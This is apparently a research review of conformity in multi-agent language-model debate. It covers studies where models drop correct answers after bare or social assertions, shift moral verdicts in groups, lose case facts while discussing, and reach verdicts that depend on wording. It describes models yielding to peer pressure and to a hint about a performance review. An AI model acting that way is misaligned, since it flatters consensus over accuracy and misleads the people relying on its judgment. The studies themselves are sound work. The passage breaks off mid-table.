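A peer's message has a speaker and an answer, and either could cause a model to revise its own answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated the two by removing the speaker. Six small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions from seven datasets. The experimenters then added six lines to the prompt, all giving the same answer, and asked again. When that answer was wrong, it was the wrong option the model had rated most probable. In the condition without a speaker, each line read only "The answer is B", or whichever option applied.

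| Text inserted before the second answer | Right answers that became wrong, when the lines asserted a wrong answer | Wrong answers that became right, when the lines asserted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check, no answer asserted | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders, no answer asserted | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six assertions without a speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The same assertions from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% | 55.5% |
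| Named people who are fairly sure | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the lines were not attributed to any speaker. Lines attributed to numbered people misled the models less often than unattributed lines did, and lines attributed to an expert panel misled them only 13 points more often. When the lines asserted an option that did not exist, the error rate fell to 15.2%, so the models were responding to a possible answer and not simply to extra text.

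The wrong answer misled the models 67.7% of the time even when it appeared in a corrupted log file, which no user would seem to endorse. This test was useful because a model could take an unattributed line as coming from the user. Labels reduced the effect when they made the text look like poor evidence. In a separate test with two of the models, the bare assertions produced errors in 97% of cases, compared with 52% when the prompt called them an unrelated random string.

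Repetition and the number of speakers also had separate effects. In another test with those two models, one bare assertion misled them in 91.6% of cases, and one named speaker did so in 51.3%. An assertion repeated six times misled them in 74.7% of cases, and six different speakers did so in 62.7%. If the models had counted agents as independent witnesses, they should have found the six speakers more convincing than the repeated assertion.

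These results may not carry over to larger models or moral questions. In Wang and Koch's experiment on moral dilemmas, GPT-4o was far more likely to adopt a planted rating when the prompt attributed the rating to GPT-4o itself rather than to another AI. Wang and Koch always named a source, so their results don't show how GPT-4o would have treated the same rating without one. Still, the difference suggests attribution can matter much more than it did for Hu and Qu's small models.

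### Treating peers as evidence or trying to fit in

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational conformity (treating others' answers as evidence) from normative conformity (going along to fit in). The distinction matters because normative conformity gives no support to a verdict, no matter how much the others know.

It isn't clear that a language model has either motive, but experimenters can test which cues change its behaviour. Bito and colleagues asked a model to vote in a meeting of 20 on whether to display apples or bananas in a room, a choice with no correct answer. The prompt gave the model a preference for one fruit and said that several colleagues preferred the other. In one condition the ballot was secret, and in the other everyone would see each vote. The colleagues had the same knowledge of fruit in both conditions, so the experimenters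 counted any extra conformity in the open ballot as normative.

Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was open. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the open ballot, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. To test informational conformity, Bito et al. told the models that their colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five models then followed their colleagues more often. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, did not respond to any of these cues.

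The experiment shows that purely social details can change a vote. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in a debate, because the prompt assigned the preference and the choice was trivial. Three of the six models ran at temperature zero and two at 0.1, so many of the 120 repetitions of each condition may have just reproduced the same answer.

*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested models on audit judgments, which have clearer rules than moral dilemmas do. No model yielded significantly when a client asked for a lower estimate, but some yielded to pressure for a more conservative one, mostly when the pressure came from inside their own firm. The models behaved alike where professional norms were explicit and differently where the norms left room for judgment. Contested moral dilemmas leave much room for judgment, so models may also differ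 widely in how they respond to pressure when deliberating on them.

Shared identity is another cue that has no bearing on whether an answer is right. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials when the prompt mentioned no groups, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "Blue" and "Green". The colour labels, though meaningless, reduced conformity to the other group the most, to 4.2%.

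A lone peer with the right answer could increase conformity, which rose to 21.4% when that peer belonged to the other group and the wrong majority belonged to the model's own. These effects were smaller than in the human study that inspired the experiment, where conformity was 58% with one's own group and 8% with another. They mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, which also halved conformity in the condition without group labels, to 6.7%. Speaker labels could still affect who follows whom in a debate between different models.

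### Correcting errors and spreading them

Peers who agree on a wrong answer can sway models more than peers who agree on the right one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small open models with six simulated peers. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers instead agreed on a wrong answer, the share of the models' right answers that became wrong rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six agreed on the right answer, the share of wrong answers that became right rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

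The title overstates what this comparison can show. In the baseline, half of the peers already supported the right answer and no wrong answer had more than one supporter, so unanimous correct peers could add less than unanimous wrong peers. In Hu and Qu's data, where the baseline was a plain request to double-check, the asymmetry almost disappears, with named peers raising harmful changes by 56.5 percentage points and beneficial ones by 55.8. Hao and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. When at least one peer was right, copies with a wrong answer adopted the right one 33% of the time. Copies with a right answer adopted a wrong one 24% of the time, after an adjustment for how many peers shared the copy's own answer.

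Models also varied widely around this average. Qwen2.5-7B switched from a right answer to its unanimous peers' wrong one in 96% of cases, and from a wrong answer to their right one in 98%, so the correctness of the peers' answer made almost no difference. Gemma-2-9B made these changes in only 18% and 5% of cases, respectively.

A more basic problem with a group of copies is that it often contains no copy that could correct an error. Of the wrong answers that GPT-4o kept when it reconsidered alone, 49% came from copies with no correct peer and 11% from copies whose peers were mostly correct. Wrong answers can also converge. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 57% of initially wrong answers changed to the wrong answer that all the peers shared. These changes increased agreement but not accuracy.

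### Newer models that rarely change position

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports few differences between models' initial and final answers, unlike the many experiments in which models readily give way. Committees of two or three members discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some committees used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three versions of GPT-5.6, and others combined Terra with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each member chose an answer before the debate and reported its current choice with every reply. Depending on the committee, between 92.2% and 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones.

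The members' tone changed far more than their positions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous message, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in debates between two members, they changed their answers in only about 5% of turns. Frequent concessions or objections in a transcript therefore don't reliably show whether anyone has changed position.

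Part of the gap between this result and Hao and colleagues' comes from the choice of questions. Qian counted all 50 questions, including those on which the members agreed from the start, whereas the 50.6% rate of change in GPT-4o's debates covers only disputed questions. If the GPT-4o copies would have kept all their answers on the undisputed questions, their rate across all questions would be about 11%, much closer to the 3.4% to 7.8% for Qian's committees.

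Lack of opposition does not fully explain why members rarely changed their choices. In a supplementary test, Qian secretly instructed one member to argue against the message it was answering. The other member then changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. The opposition may not have been very convincing, though, because the prompt also contained both members' initial answers, so a model could see that its opponent had originally agreed with it.

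The prompts probably also contributed. Qian told members not to change position merely because they had to report it, while Hao and colleagues asked theirs to reconsider. GPT-4o responded differently to "answer again" and "reconsider", which shows that such wording matters.

The members had also stated an answer before they heard anyone else, so these committees tested whether models abandon a stated position, not whether they follow an opening speaker before stating one. Qian measured how likely the open-weight models were to choose each option. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of the option it went on to choose was 46% before the debate and 93% by its first turn, when the prompt included its own stated answer. For Inkling, the figure rose from 78% to 99%. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer, but by then the prompt also contained a peer's message.

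Newer models may simply change their answers less often. All of Qian's models reasoned before they answered, and step-by-step reasoning reduced conformity in several of the older experiments. In Qu and colleagues' study, models gave up 64% of their right answers when their peers were unanimously wrong, but only 37% when they reasoned step by step. Wang and Koch also found that GPT-5.4 was much less likely than GPT-4o to adopt a planted moral rating. But some recent models are still unstable. The December 2025 version of Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its disputed answers when working alone.

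The kind of question is the hardest factor to assess. When a model is unsure of its answer to an exam question, it has reason to treat a peer's answer as possibly more accurate. An opinion question may have no correct answer, and the model may have a firm default. Measuring how much this matters would require running the same models on both kinds of question with the same instructions. For now, Qian's result cannot establish that newer models have stopped conforming, because the choice of questions, the prompts and the early commitment explain too much of the gap.

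### Implications for moral verdicts

Most of these experiments used questions with correct answers. Qian's 50 questions include a few moral ones, such as whether suicide can be justified, but the published rates combine them with questions about trade policy and foreign leaders. In one transcript, GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer about homosexuality from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable" after Inkling argued that people would ordinarily read the question as being about same-sex relationships. Terra had rejected moral condemnation from the start, so the argument changed its reading of the question more than its moral view.

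Wang and Koch's study is still the closest conformity experiment on moral dilemmas, and it also shows why a control is necessary. In four of the seven models, agents ended with less than 50% confidence in their original rating more often when all three peers supported it than when one supported it and two opposed it. Pressure from opposing peers cannot explain the loss of confidence when all three peers agreed with the agent. No study published by December 2026 appears to have compared solitary reconsideration, peers' verdicts and peers' reasons on the same moral dilemmas.

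Models are likely to revise their verdicts often on ambiguous dilemmas, even when they deliberate alone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that moral verdicts were least stable on these dilemmas, and that a model's consistency across identical runs predicted how often rewording changed its verdict. Researchers tend to choose ambiguous dilemmas for debates because agents disagree on them, but these are also the cases in which an agent is most likely to change its verdict even without a debate.

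This leaves some doubt about the revisions in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's synchronous debates. Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1, or about 83% of those in which the two had initially disagreed. That is far above any rate at which GPT-4o revised its verdicts alone, though nobody has measured how often Claude does so on these dilemmas. At least three quarters of Claude's changes ended on the verdict that GPT-4.1 had kept, which also suggests peer influence. Some of the changes would probably have happened without GPT-4.1, but probably not most of them.

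The first-speaker effect is better established, because a late speaker in a round-robin debate has no earlier verdict of its own to revise. GPT-4.1's within-round conformity is therefore not a by-product of reconsidering. The right control is how often the same two models agree when neither has seen the other's answer, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured. Hu and Qu's results suggest that a late speaker might follow a verdict in its prompt even if no agent had stated it. "Conformity" would then be misleading, but the group's verdict would still depend on the opening message.

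Researchers can test whether an agent responds to the content of an argument without deciding which moral verdict is right, as they would have to do to sort revisions into corrections and errors. In 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, Hao and colleagues had a single peer give a wrong answer in different forms. GPT-4o adopted it 64% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78% when the peer added generic text that didn't help solve the question, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the same answers in 20%, 12% and 37% of cases, so only the specific explanation made it more likely to adopt them.

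The same comparison would work on questions with no known correct answer. In Nora's case, one version of a peer's message could argue from the broken promise, and another of the same length could only describe how carefully the peer had thought. An agent that sided with the peer equally often after either version would be responding to the presence of a paragraph rather than to the argument about Nora.

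## Comparisons of group verdicts with those of a single model

Researchers compare the final verdicts of groups with those of single models on the same cases to find out whether peer influence pushes verdicts in a consistent direction. If it does, a group will reliably reach a different verdict from the one its model gives alone. Peer influence could also push verdicts in all directions and leave the average unchanged.

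### Greater acceptance of direct harm

Keshmirian and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. A model working alone read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the act once, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). They compared this rating with the ratings that two or three copies of the same model gave privately after six rounds of seeking consensus. They ran every trial three times.

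Most of the dilemmas came from moral psychology and involved harming one person for the benefit of several. The harm is direct in personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, and indirect in impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result. In the study, a higher rating counts as more utilitarian, meaning more weight on total welfare than on rules against harm.

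Across both kinds of dilemma, group discussion raised the log-odds of a rating above any given point by 0.31, which made the odds 1.36 times as high as for a model working alone. For personal dilemmas, the estimate was 0.59, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. If a model working alone rated such acts 5 or higher 30% of the time, its groups would do so about 44% of the time. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

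The size of the shift varied widely between models.

| Model | Shift from single model to group (logit scale) | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

The direction of the shift depended on the model in a separate set of dilemmas, which contrasted harmful actions with harmful omissions, such as not telling a close friend about a partner's affair. Groups of Qwen3 and QwQ became more accepting of harmful actions, while groups of Qwen2.5 became less accepting of them. Groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of omissions. The consistent finding therefore concerns direct, personal harm, which is narrower than the paper's title, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, suggests.

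### What might cause the shift

Human groups also tend to accept more harm for the sake of the greater good than individuals do. To find out why, psychologists have used dilemmas that separately vary whether an act has the best consequences and whether it breaks a moral norm. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues, in which the shift came entirely from greater sensitivity to consequences. The groups cared about norms as much as individuals did, and were no more inclined to act regardless of consequences and norms.

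On the same kind of dilemma, the language models showed no common mechanism. When the researchers pooled the results from all six models, the only significant increase was for acts that had the best consequences and broke no norm. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more accepting of norm-breaking acts that had the best consequences. Groups of Llama 3.3 did too, but they also became more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes, which greater concern for welfare cannot explain.

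The paper suggests that some models became more impartial in groups, giving more equal weight to everyone's welfare. Its evidence is a questionnaire that measures impartial concern separately from willingness to harm people as a means to an end. According to the text, groups scored higher on impartial concern. But the published table, read as labelled, shows impartial concern falling in five of the six models and willingness to harm rising in five. The text and the table cannot both be right, so this explanation is unreliable.

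Another possibility is that agents in a discussion become more approving in general. An automated emotion classifier labeled approval as the main emotion in 12% of the arguments that models wrote alone and 33% of those from groups. A second classifier labeled disgust as the main emotion in 39% and 19%, respectively. Some of this approval may be for the other agents rather than the act, since agents often begin by praising the previous message.

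The paper's sample discussion follows this pattern. A parent in an occupied country must hand over one of two children for fatal medical experiments, or the enemy will take both. The first agent gives choosing one child a rating of 2, and the second gives it a 3. They then raise their ratings to 4 and 5. By the end of the sixth round both are at 6, and their private ratings are 7 and 6. Neither agent ever argues for a lower rating. In its second message, one agent describes the choice as an act of "moral resilience", and both keep repeating the phrase without adding anything about the case. Averaging the opening ratings could not produce this result, because the final ratings are far above both. Each agent seems to have taken the other's slightly higher rating as a reason to go higher still.

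The private ratings are some evidence that the shift was not merely politeness, because it remained when the prompt told the agents that the others would not see their answers, although that prompt still contained the whole discussion. The study also lacks a control for reconsideration. Agents in groups gave seven ratings, while a model working alone gave one, so some of the shift might have occurred if a single copy had reread and revised its own argument six times. A general drift towards the middle of the scale would also look like a utilitarian shift, because average solo ratings of the personal dilemmas were all below the neutral midpoint of 4, ranging from 2.7 for GPT-4.1 to 3.6 for QwQ.

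### Five different models and human preferences

Groups of different models might avoid a drift that copies of one model share. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, a small unpublished report from Groningen, Todorov, Müller and colleagues tested such groups on 1,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The five models were Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and a DeepSeek model. They first voted privately, then read one another's votes and reasons and spoke in a random order for up to five rounds. They agreed on 364 dilemmas at the start and 947 by the end.

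Todorov and colleagues compared the verdicts with human preferences on nine attributes, such as species, age and the number of lives. They scored each preference by how much the attribute changes the chance of being spared. If people choosing between humans and animals spare the humans 80% of the time and the animals 20%, the score for species is 0.6. The average distance from the human scores was 0.209 for the pooled private votes and 0.315 for the groups' decisions. The distance grew most for species, from 0.03 to 0.37, because the groups almost always saved humans, while people do so less consistently. Only the scores for age and gender moved closer to the human scores.

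The report concludes that debate turned graded preferences into simple rules, such as always saving humans. However, much of the reported increase in distance from human scores may come from pooling the models' private votes, which lets their deviations cancel out. Llama's private score for species was 0.14 and Grok's was 1.0, yet the five models averaged 0.61, close to the human score of about 0.6. When each model is scored separately, the average distance rises by only about a third as much, from 0.277 before debate to 0.313 after it.

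A group also has to settle on one option, which exaggerates its members' preferences even without discussion. If five independent agents would each save the humans 80% of the time, a majority vote saves them 94% of the time, which raises the species score from 0.60 to 0.88. Todorov and colleagues do not compare the debates with a majority vote in their main results, so it is unclear how much of the change came from debate.

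The groups also had a strong preference on whether to favour road users who obey the law, but it was the opposite of people's, which looks suspicious. This may be a coding error, but reversing the sign would lower both distances by the same amount, so the increase would not change.

The individual votes are more informative about debate. Qwen3 began closest to human preferences, at a distance of 0.111, and ended at a distance of 0.320. It was the model that most often began in the minority and most often changed its vote, doing so in 34% of dilemmas. Across all models, the odds of changing a vote were about 27 times as high for an agent that started in the minority, after adjustment for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments. By the end, all five models had nearly the same preferences.

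Closeness to average human preferences does not measure moral correctness, as the report acknowledges. But the result shows that mixing models did not preserve their differences, since the group mostly adopted whatever rule the majority already favoured.

### A return to the model default

The copies in Keshmirian and colleagues' study began with their own views and moved away from what their model would say alone. Wan and colleagues found that agents moved toward their model's solo answer when they began with views that were not their own. The researchers assigned each agent a "yes" or "no" answer to whether the author of a Reddit post was in the wrong, along with some of the facts. After three rounds of discussion, they compared the group's majority answer with the one the same model gave when it read the full post by itself.

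| Model | Group majority matches the model's direct answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72–76% |
| Gemini 3 | 68–71% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 66–69% |

The ranges cover three setups that differed in which agents could read which others. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would match half the time if both answers were equally common, and more often if one answer was more common. Groups therefore seem to be pulled towards the model's default answer, but only moderately, since between a quarter and a third of them reached the opposite verdict.

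The agents also used fewer facts from round to round. In one case, a woman plans to say nothing more about her boyfriend's expired passport and to go on their holiday without him. One agent began with six facts and the assigned view that she was in the wrong. After two rounds it mentioned only two of those facts, and it eventually changed sides. Wan and colleagues suggest that the other agents persuaded it only once it had lost the relevant facts.

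The researchers ran a control without other agents to check whether rewriting an answer several times was enough to cause such losses. On questions drawn from news articles, GPT-4.1 agents that revised their answers alone for three rounds lost 19% of the critical facts, while agents that could all read one another's answers lost 68%. The facts that survived discussion tended to be more general than those that disappeared. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining anywhere in the group gave a misleading picture of the Reddit dilemma in 31% of cases after one round and 65% after three.

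Losing the particulars of a case may partly explain why groups return to the default. Without them, agents have little to reason from except general claims, and on these the model's usual inclination is likely to prevail. Agents instructed to be stubborn kept more varied positions but lost facts at nearly the same rate.

Wan and colleagues also tested 100 clear cases, on which human judges agreed and the model had given the expected answer by itself. Groups got 19.2% of them wrong, although the agents had the necessary facts between them. The experimenters chose cases that the single model had got right, gave no agent all the facts and assigned the opening positions, so the result does not show that discussion is generally worse than a single answer.

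Repeated runs agree more often when groups return to the default verdict. If this return raises the chance of the default verdict from 70% to 95%, the chance that two runs match rises from 58% to about 90%. Agreement can therefore rise without any agent reasoning better.

Suppose the model's default verdict in Nora's case is "not wrong". In one run, an agent objects that she broke a confidence, but the agents stop mentioning this after two rounds. In another run, no agent raises the objection. Both groups answer "not wrong", although neither has weighed the broken confidence against the brother's misuse of the money. Their agreement comes from the default they share and adds no support to the verdict.

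The default verdict may still be good, but a single answer or a small independent vote would usually have produced it with less computation, so the discussion should get no credit for it. The discussion is a reason to trust the verdict only if the outcome depends on the considerations that agents raise. Suppose one agent learns that the brother wanted secrecy because their parents had threatened to throw him out. Agreement between runs is more reassuring if that information can change the verdict when it matters and an irrelevant detail cannot.

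### Personas and stronger speakers

Designers often give agents different personas to get a wider range of views. Liu and colleagues paired agents whose personas had led them to disagree about who was to blame in a relationship dilemma. The two argued for up to five rounds and gave a rating after each turn, from 1 for blaming the dilemma's author to 5 for blaming the other party. The researchers had chosen dilemmas that human judges rated exactly 3 on average.

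With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of personas averaged below 3, so the models blamed the author more than people did. The persona changed how much a model blamed the author, but not the direction of its lean. Authoritarian-right personas were the harshest and libertarian-left ones the most lenient. Qwen3 instead blamed the other party more often. A panel of varied personas can therefore keep the underlying model's lean and look more diverse than it is.

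In the debates, libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. Personas high in openness or agreeableness also agreed more often and tended to be easier to persuade. A designer who assigns one side an agreeable persona and the other a disagreeable one may therefore favour the second side in every run. The agents were more confident in their ratings by the end of a debate whether or not they had changed them, so rising confidence is a poor measure of the quality of the arguments.

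Liu and colleagues also reversed the speaking order, which made no significant difference to how often agents agreed or how confident they were. This result does not rule out a first-speaker effect on verdicts, because reversing the order could change which side wins without changing how many debates end in agreement. The agents had also rated the dilemma before the debate, and in other experiments agents were harder to sway if they had already given a verdict of their own.

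In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined what sways an agent with no assigned side. Debaters argued for or against a proposal on one of five topics, including the death penalty, immigration and basic income. After each of three turns, a GPT-4o agent told to stay neutral chose the most persuasive debater.

| Debaters in favour of the proposal | Debaters against it | Turns in which the neutral agent sided with those in favour |
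|---|---|---|
| Two | One of equal strength | 64–72% |
| One | Two of equal strength | 39–42% |
| One stronger model | One weaker model | 74% |
| One weaker model | One stronger model | 40% |
| One stronger model | Two weaker models | 66% |
| Two weaker models | One stronger model | 42% |

The effect of numbers, which the paper interprets as conformity to the majority, has a simpler explanation. The neutral agent picked an individual debater, so if all three were equally likely to be the most persuasive, a side with two of them would win two thirds of the turns. The observed rates are close to that. Two debaters also have twice as many chances to speak as one.

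The effect of strength needs a different explanation, since one stronger model usually beat two weaker ones. Stronger models may have found better arguments, or they may have presented equally good arguments more persuasively. Either way, the stronger model had an advantage on whichever side the experimenters placed it. If a designer always assigns the stronger model to the same moral position, the verdicts will consistently lean towards that position, even if the weaker model has the better case.

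### Why more runs do not remove a shift

A shift comes from the format of a deliberation, such as the number of agents, their personas or the request for consensus, and the format stays the same in every run. If it changes a group's rating by a constant amount, the rating in run r is

rating_r = m + s + e_r

Here m is the model's average rating when it works alone, s is the shift that the format causes, and e_r is the chance variation in run r. Averaging n independent runs shrinks the typical size of e_r by a factor of √n but does not change s. If a model's solo ratings average 3.0 and its groups' ratings average 3.8, the average of a hundred discussions will still be very close to 3.8 rather than 3.0.

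When verdicts are yes-or-no, taking the majority over more runs can widen the gap between solo and group results. Suppose a model working alone calls an act acceptable 40% of the time. A shift of the size that Keshmirian and colleagues found for personal dilemmas would raise this to about 55% in a group. One solo answer and one group verdict would often agree by chance. But a majority over 101 solo answers would be "unacceptable" 98% of the time, while a majority over 101 group verdicts would be "acceptable" about 83% of the time. Anyone who repeated only one procedure would see a stable verdict and have no reason to suspect that the other procedure would usually contradict it.

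To detect a shift, researchers have to compare formats and change one feature at a time. In most of these studies, the solo and group conditions differ in several ways. The group condition in Keshmirian and colleagues' study added other agents, more rounds and a request for consensus, any of which could have contributed to a shift.

A single model's answer also depends on how the question is worded, so it isn't a neutral standard. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, re-examined a finding that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers than a reasoning model to the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several. The original prompt asked "Should I...?", and GPT-4o often refused to give advice. With other wordings, such as asking whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested converged on the utilitarian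 answer. A researcher who compared a group's answers with GPT-4o's answers to the original prompt could therefore report a utilitarian shift that came mostly from the wording.

The format can include even an agent that takes no position, such as a moderator, whose role would be the same in every repetition. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), two agents instructed to be contrary ended with more similar statements when their moderator was assigned to build consensus than when it was neutral. Similarity was measured by an automated comparison of the texts' meaning, which may miss a difference in verdict.

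These results don't show that a shift is a mistake. The group verdict would be better if groups accepted more harm because their members had noticed benefits that a single copy overlooked. The evidence for this is weak, because Llama's groups also became more favourable to the worst outcomes and the agents in the sample discussion kept raising their ratings without new reasons. Averaging over several formats would not show which verdict is better, because the result would depend on how the designer chose and weighted the formats.

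## Experiments that repeat or slightly alter the same deliberation

Researchers start the same deliberation many times, sometimes with a trivial change, and compare the outcomes. This is the most direct way to measure how much a verdict depends on chance events early in a discussion, but it cannot reveal a systematic shift. Sociologists used this design with people before anyone tried it with language models.

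### Parallel groups of people

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 website visitors. Some visitors chose songs without knowing what others had chosen. The rest entered one of eight parallel "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads. The study ran two experiments, each with about 700 people per world.

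The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. The worlds differed more than random halves of the independent group did. They differed even more in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity and so made earlier choices harder to ignore. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the least-liked rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

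Influence also widened the gap between hits and failures within each world. A visitor to one world would have seen clear favourites, with no sign that another world had different ones. Similarly, agents can all agree in one run of a deliberation even though they would reach a different verdict in another.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers split participants into ten separate groups, or "worlds", and in eight of them participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more favourable in some of these eight worlds and Republicans in others. Across all statements and all pairs of the eight worlds, the parties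 swapped sides in 49% of comparisons, so the outcome in one world predicted the outcome in another about as well as a coin toss would.

The first ten people to answer had a large influence. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. The gap in the two worlds without influence correlated at only 0.18 with the outcome. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.43 for what seems to be the same correlation, which is still lower.)

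In a second experiment, participants first chose an explanation for their party's position and then predicted which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100. The correlation fell to 0.42 for the first ten and was 0.69 for the worlds without influence. Macy and colleagues had expected the prize to strengthen influence. They suggest the extra tasks instead drew people's attention to the issue and away from earlier answers.

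An early lead may also fade. A reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt, cited by Macy and colleagues, found that the music worlds were converging on the choices of the independent group. The worlds in Macy and colleagues' own experiment did not converge, perhaps because participants saw only which party was ahead and not by how much. A few dissenters seldom change which party leads, although they always change a download count.

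Nobody in either study exchanged arguments, and people answered each opinion question only once. Agents in a committee read one another's reasons and return to the same question many times, so they could correct an unlucky start or reinforce it.

### Twenty versions of one policy case

Shimao and colleagues ran the corresponding test with language models. They used the committee whose exact reruns were identical and the 20 equivalent versions of each scenario. The committee was five copies of Qwen2.5-7B. It discussed 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, and each scenario offered three options. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's current state and the 15 most recent arguments, then wrote an argument and divided its support among the options.

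The paper defines fragility as the share of versions that did not lead to the most common decision. A fragility of 0.60, for example, means the most common decision came from only 8 of the 20 versions. If the other 12 are split between the two remaining options, 31% to 33% of pairs of versions end in the same decision. The lowest possible figure with three options and 20 versions is 30%, so at that fragility the decision depends almost entirely on the wording. Fragility was highest in four scenarios, one each on health, income, speech and climate.

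In the experiments by Shimao and colleagues, every agent's prompt includes the scenario text in every round, so the agents reread the altered wording each time they speak. The wording is therefore more than the initial condition that Shimao and colleagues describe, and part of the divergence could come from this repeated exposure rather than from the agents' reactions to one another. Using the altered text in the first round and the original text afterwards would separate the two.

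### The divergence slope

Besides final decisions, the study tracked how far apart the runs were in each round. For each run, it averaged the five agents' support for each of the three options. If one run's averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²), or 0.14. D(t) is the average distance over all pairs of runs in round t.

The divergence slope λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. If the line fits well, then

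D(20) ≈ D(3) × e^(17λ)

A slope of zero means the runs stay as far apart as they were in round 3. A slope of 0.0947 means the distance grows about fivefold over those 17 rounds, so a distance of 0.05 in round 3 would grow to 0.25. A slope of 0.0221 means the distance grows about 1.5-fold, so 0.05 would grow to 0.07.

The slope measures growth, so it doesn't show how large the differences are or whether they change the decision. Runs that already disagree completely in round 3 can have a slope of zero. A distance of 0.07 is enough to reverse a decision if the committee's support is 0.45 for one option and 0.40 for another, because moving 0.05 from the first to the second puts the second ahead. If one option has 0.80 of the support, a distance of 0.25 doesn't change the decision. Fragility is therefore the better measure of arbitrariness, while the slope helps show how the arbitrariness develops.

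With the reworded scenarios, slopes were positive in nearly all 12 cases, whether or not the agents had assigned roles.

### Discussion compared with a single independent judgment

The same committees also judged the scenarios once, independently and without discussion. This comparison matters most because the wording might change the decision just as often if nobody talked. Decisions were often less fragile without discussion, especially in the health, income and climate scenarios where fragility was high. On average, discussion made the outcome depend more on irrelevant wording.

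In some settings discussion did not increase fragility, and the highly fragile speech scenario is not among the paper's examples of a marked increase. Some versions also produced different decisions before any discussion, so the agents were partly enlarging existing differences.

The independent judgments in this test were also made without random sampling, unlike an ordinary vote among sampled answers. Without it, copies of one model with nearly identical prompts tend to give the same answer, which leaves little variation for a vote to average out. A vote among randomly sampled answers might depend less on wording than these one-shot judgments did, which would make discussion look worse by comparison.

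In two-player strategic games, communication can also have the opposite effect. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reports that, at temperature zero, messages removed all the measured instability in two small models, Granite 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Two others, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2, were stable in most contexts with or without messages, but messages made both unstable when the prompt gave the game a social framing. The effect of communication on stability therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

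### Commercial models, roles and memory

Most users cannot control the hardware that runs their agents. Shimao and colleagues therefore also ran committees through commercial services at temperature zero, usually 20 times with identical text. The uniform committees used only GPT-4.1-mini, while the mixed ones combined GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini. In some committees, one agent acted as chair and the others spoke for welfare, rights, equity and security. The table gives the results for one health scenario.

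| Committee | Divergence slope | Growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 | Rounds needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5-fold | 31 |
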